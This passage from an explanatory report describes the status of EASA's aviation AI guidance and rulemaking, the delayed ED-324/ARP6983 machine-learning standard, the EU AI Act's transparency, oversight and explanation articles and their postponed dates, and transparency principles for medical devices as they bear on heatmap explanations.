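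Issue 02 is not binding. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or not at all. The consultation closed on 12 August. Binding rules are to come from a separate process. EASA published the first proposal in that process, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

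The joint aviation standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

### The EU AI Act and medical devices

Three articles of the EU's AI Act bear on explanations, though none prescribes an explanation method. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and staying aware of automation bias. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but it covers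 listed uses such as employment and credit, not a car's braking.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under the EU's harmonised safety legislation, including medical devices. The Act's requirements apply to cars and aircraft through their own sectors' rules instead, which is why EASA is writing aviation specifications.

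Standards that would give these articles practical detail are only beginning to appear. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the European Commission had published the reference to the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026. Companies that follow it are presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements. This presumption does not cover transparency or human oversight, so a manufacturer cannot yet use a harmonised standard to show that its heatmaps satisfy Article 13.

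Medical device regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint guiding principles on transparency in June 2024. They ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available. A manufacturer could therefore follow the principles without providing a heatmap. If it does provide one, the trials with clinicians suggest that it should also test whether the heatmap helps clinicians reject wrong outputs.
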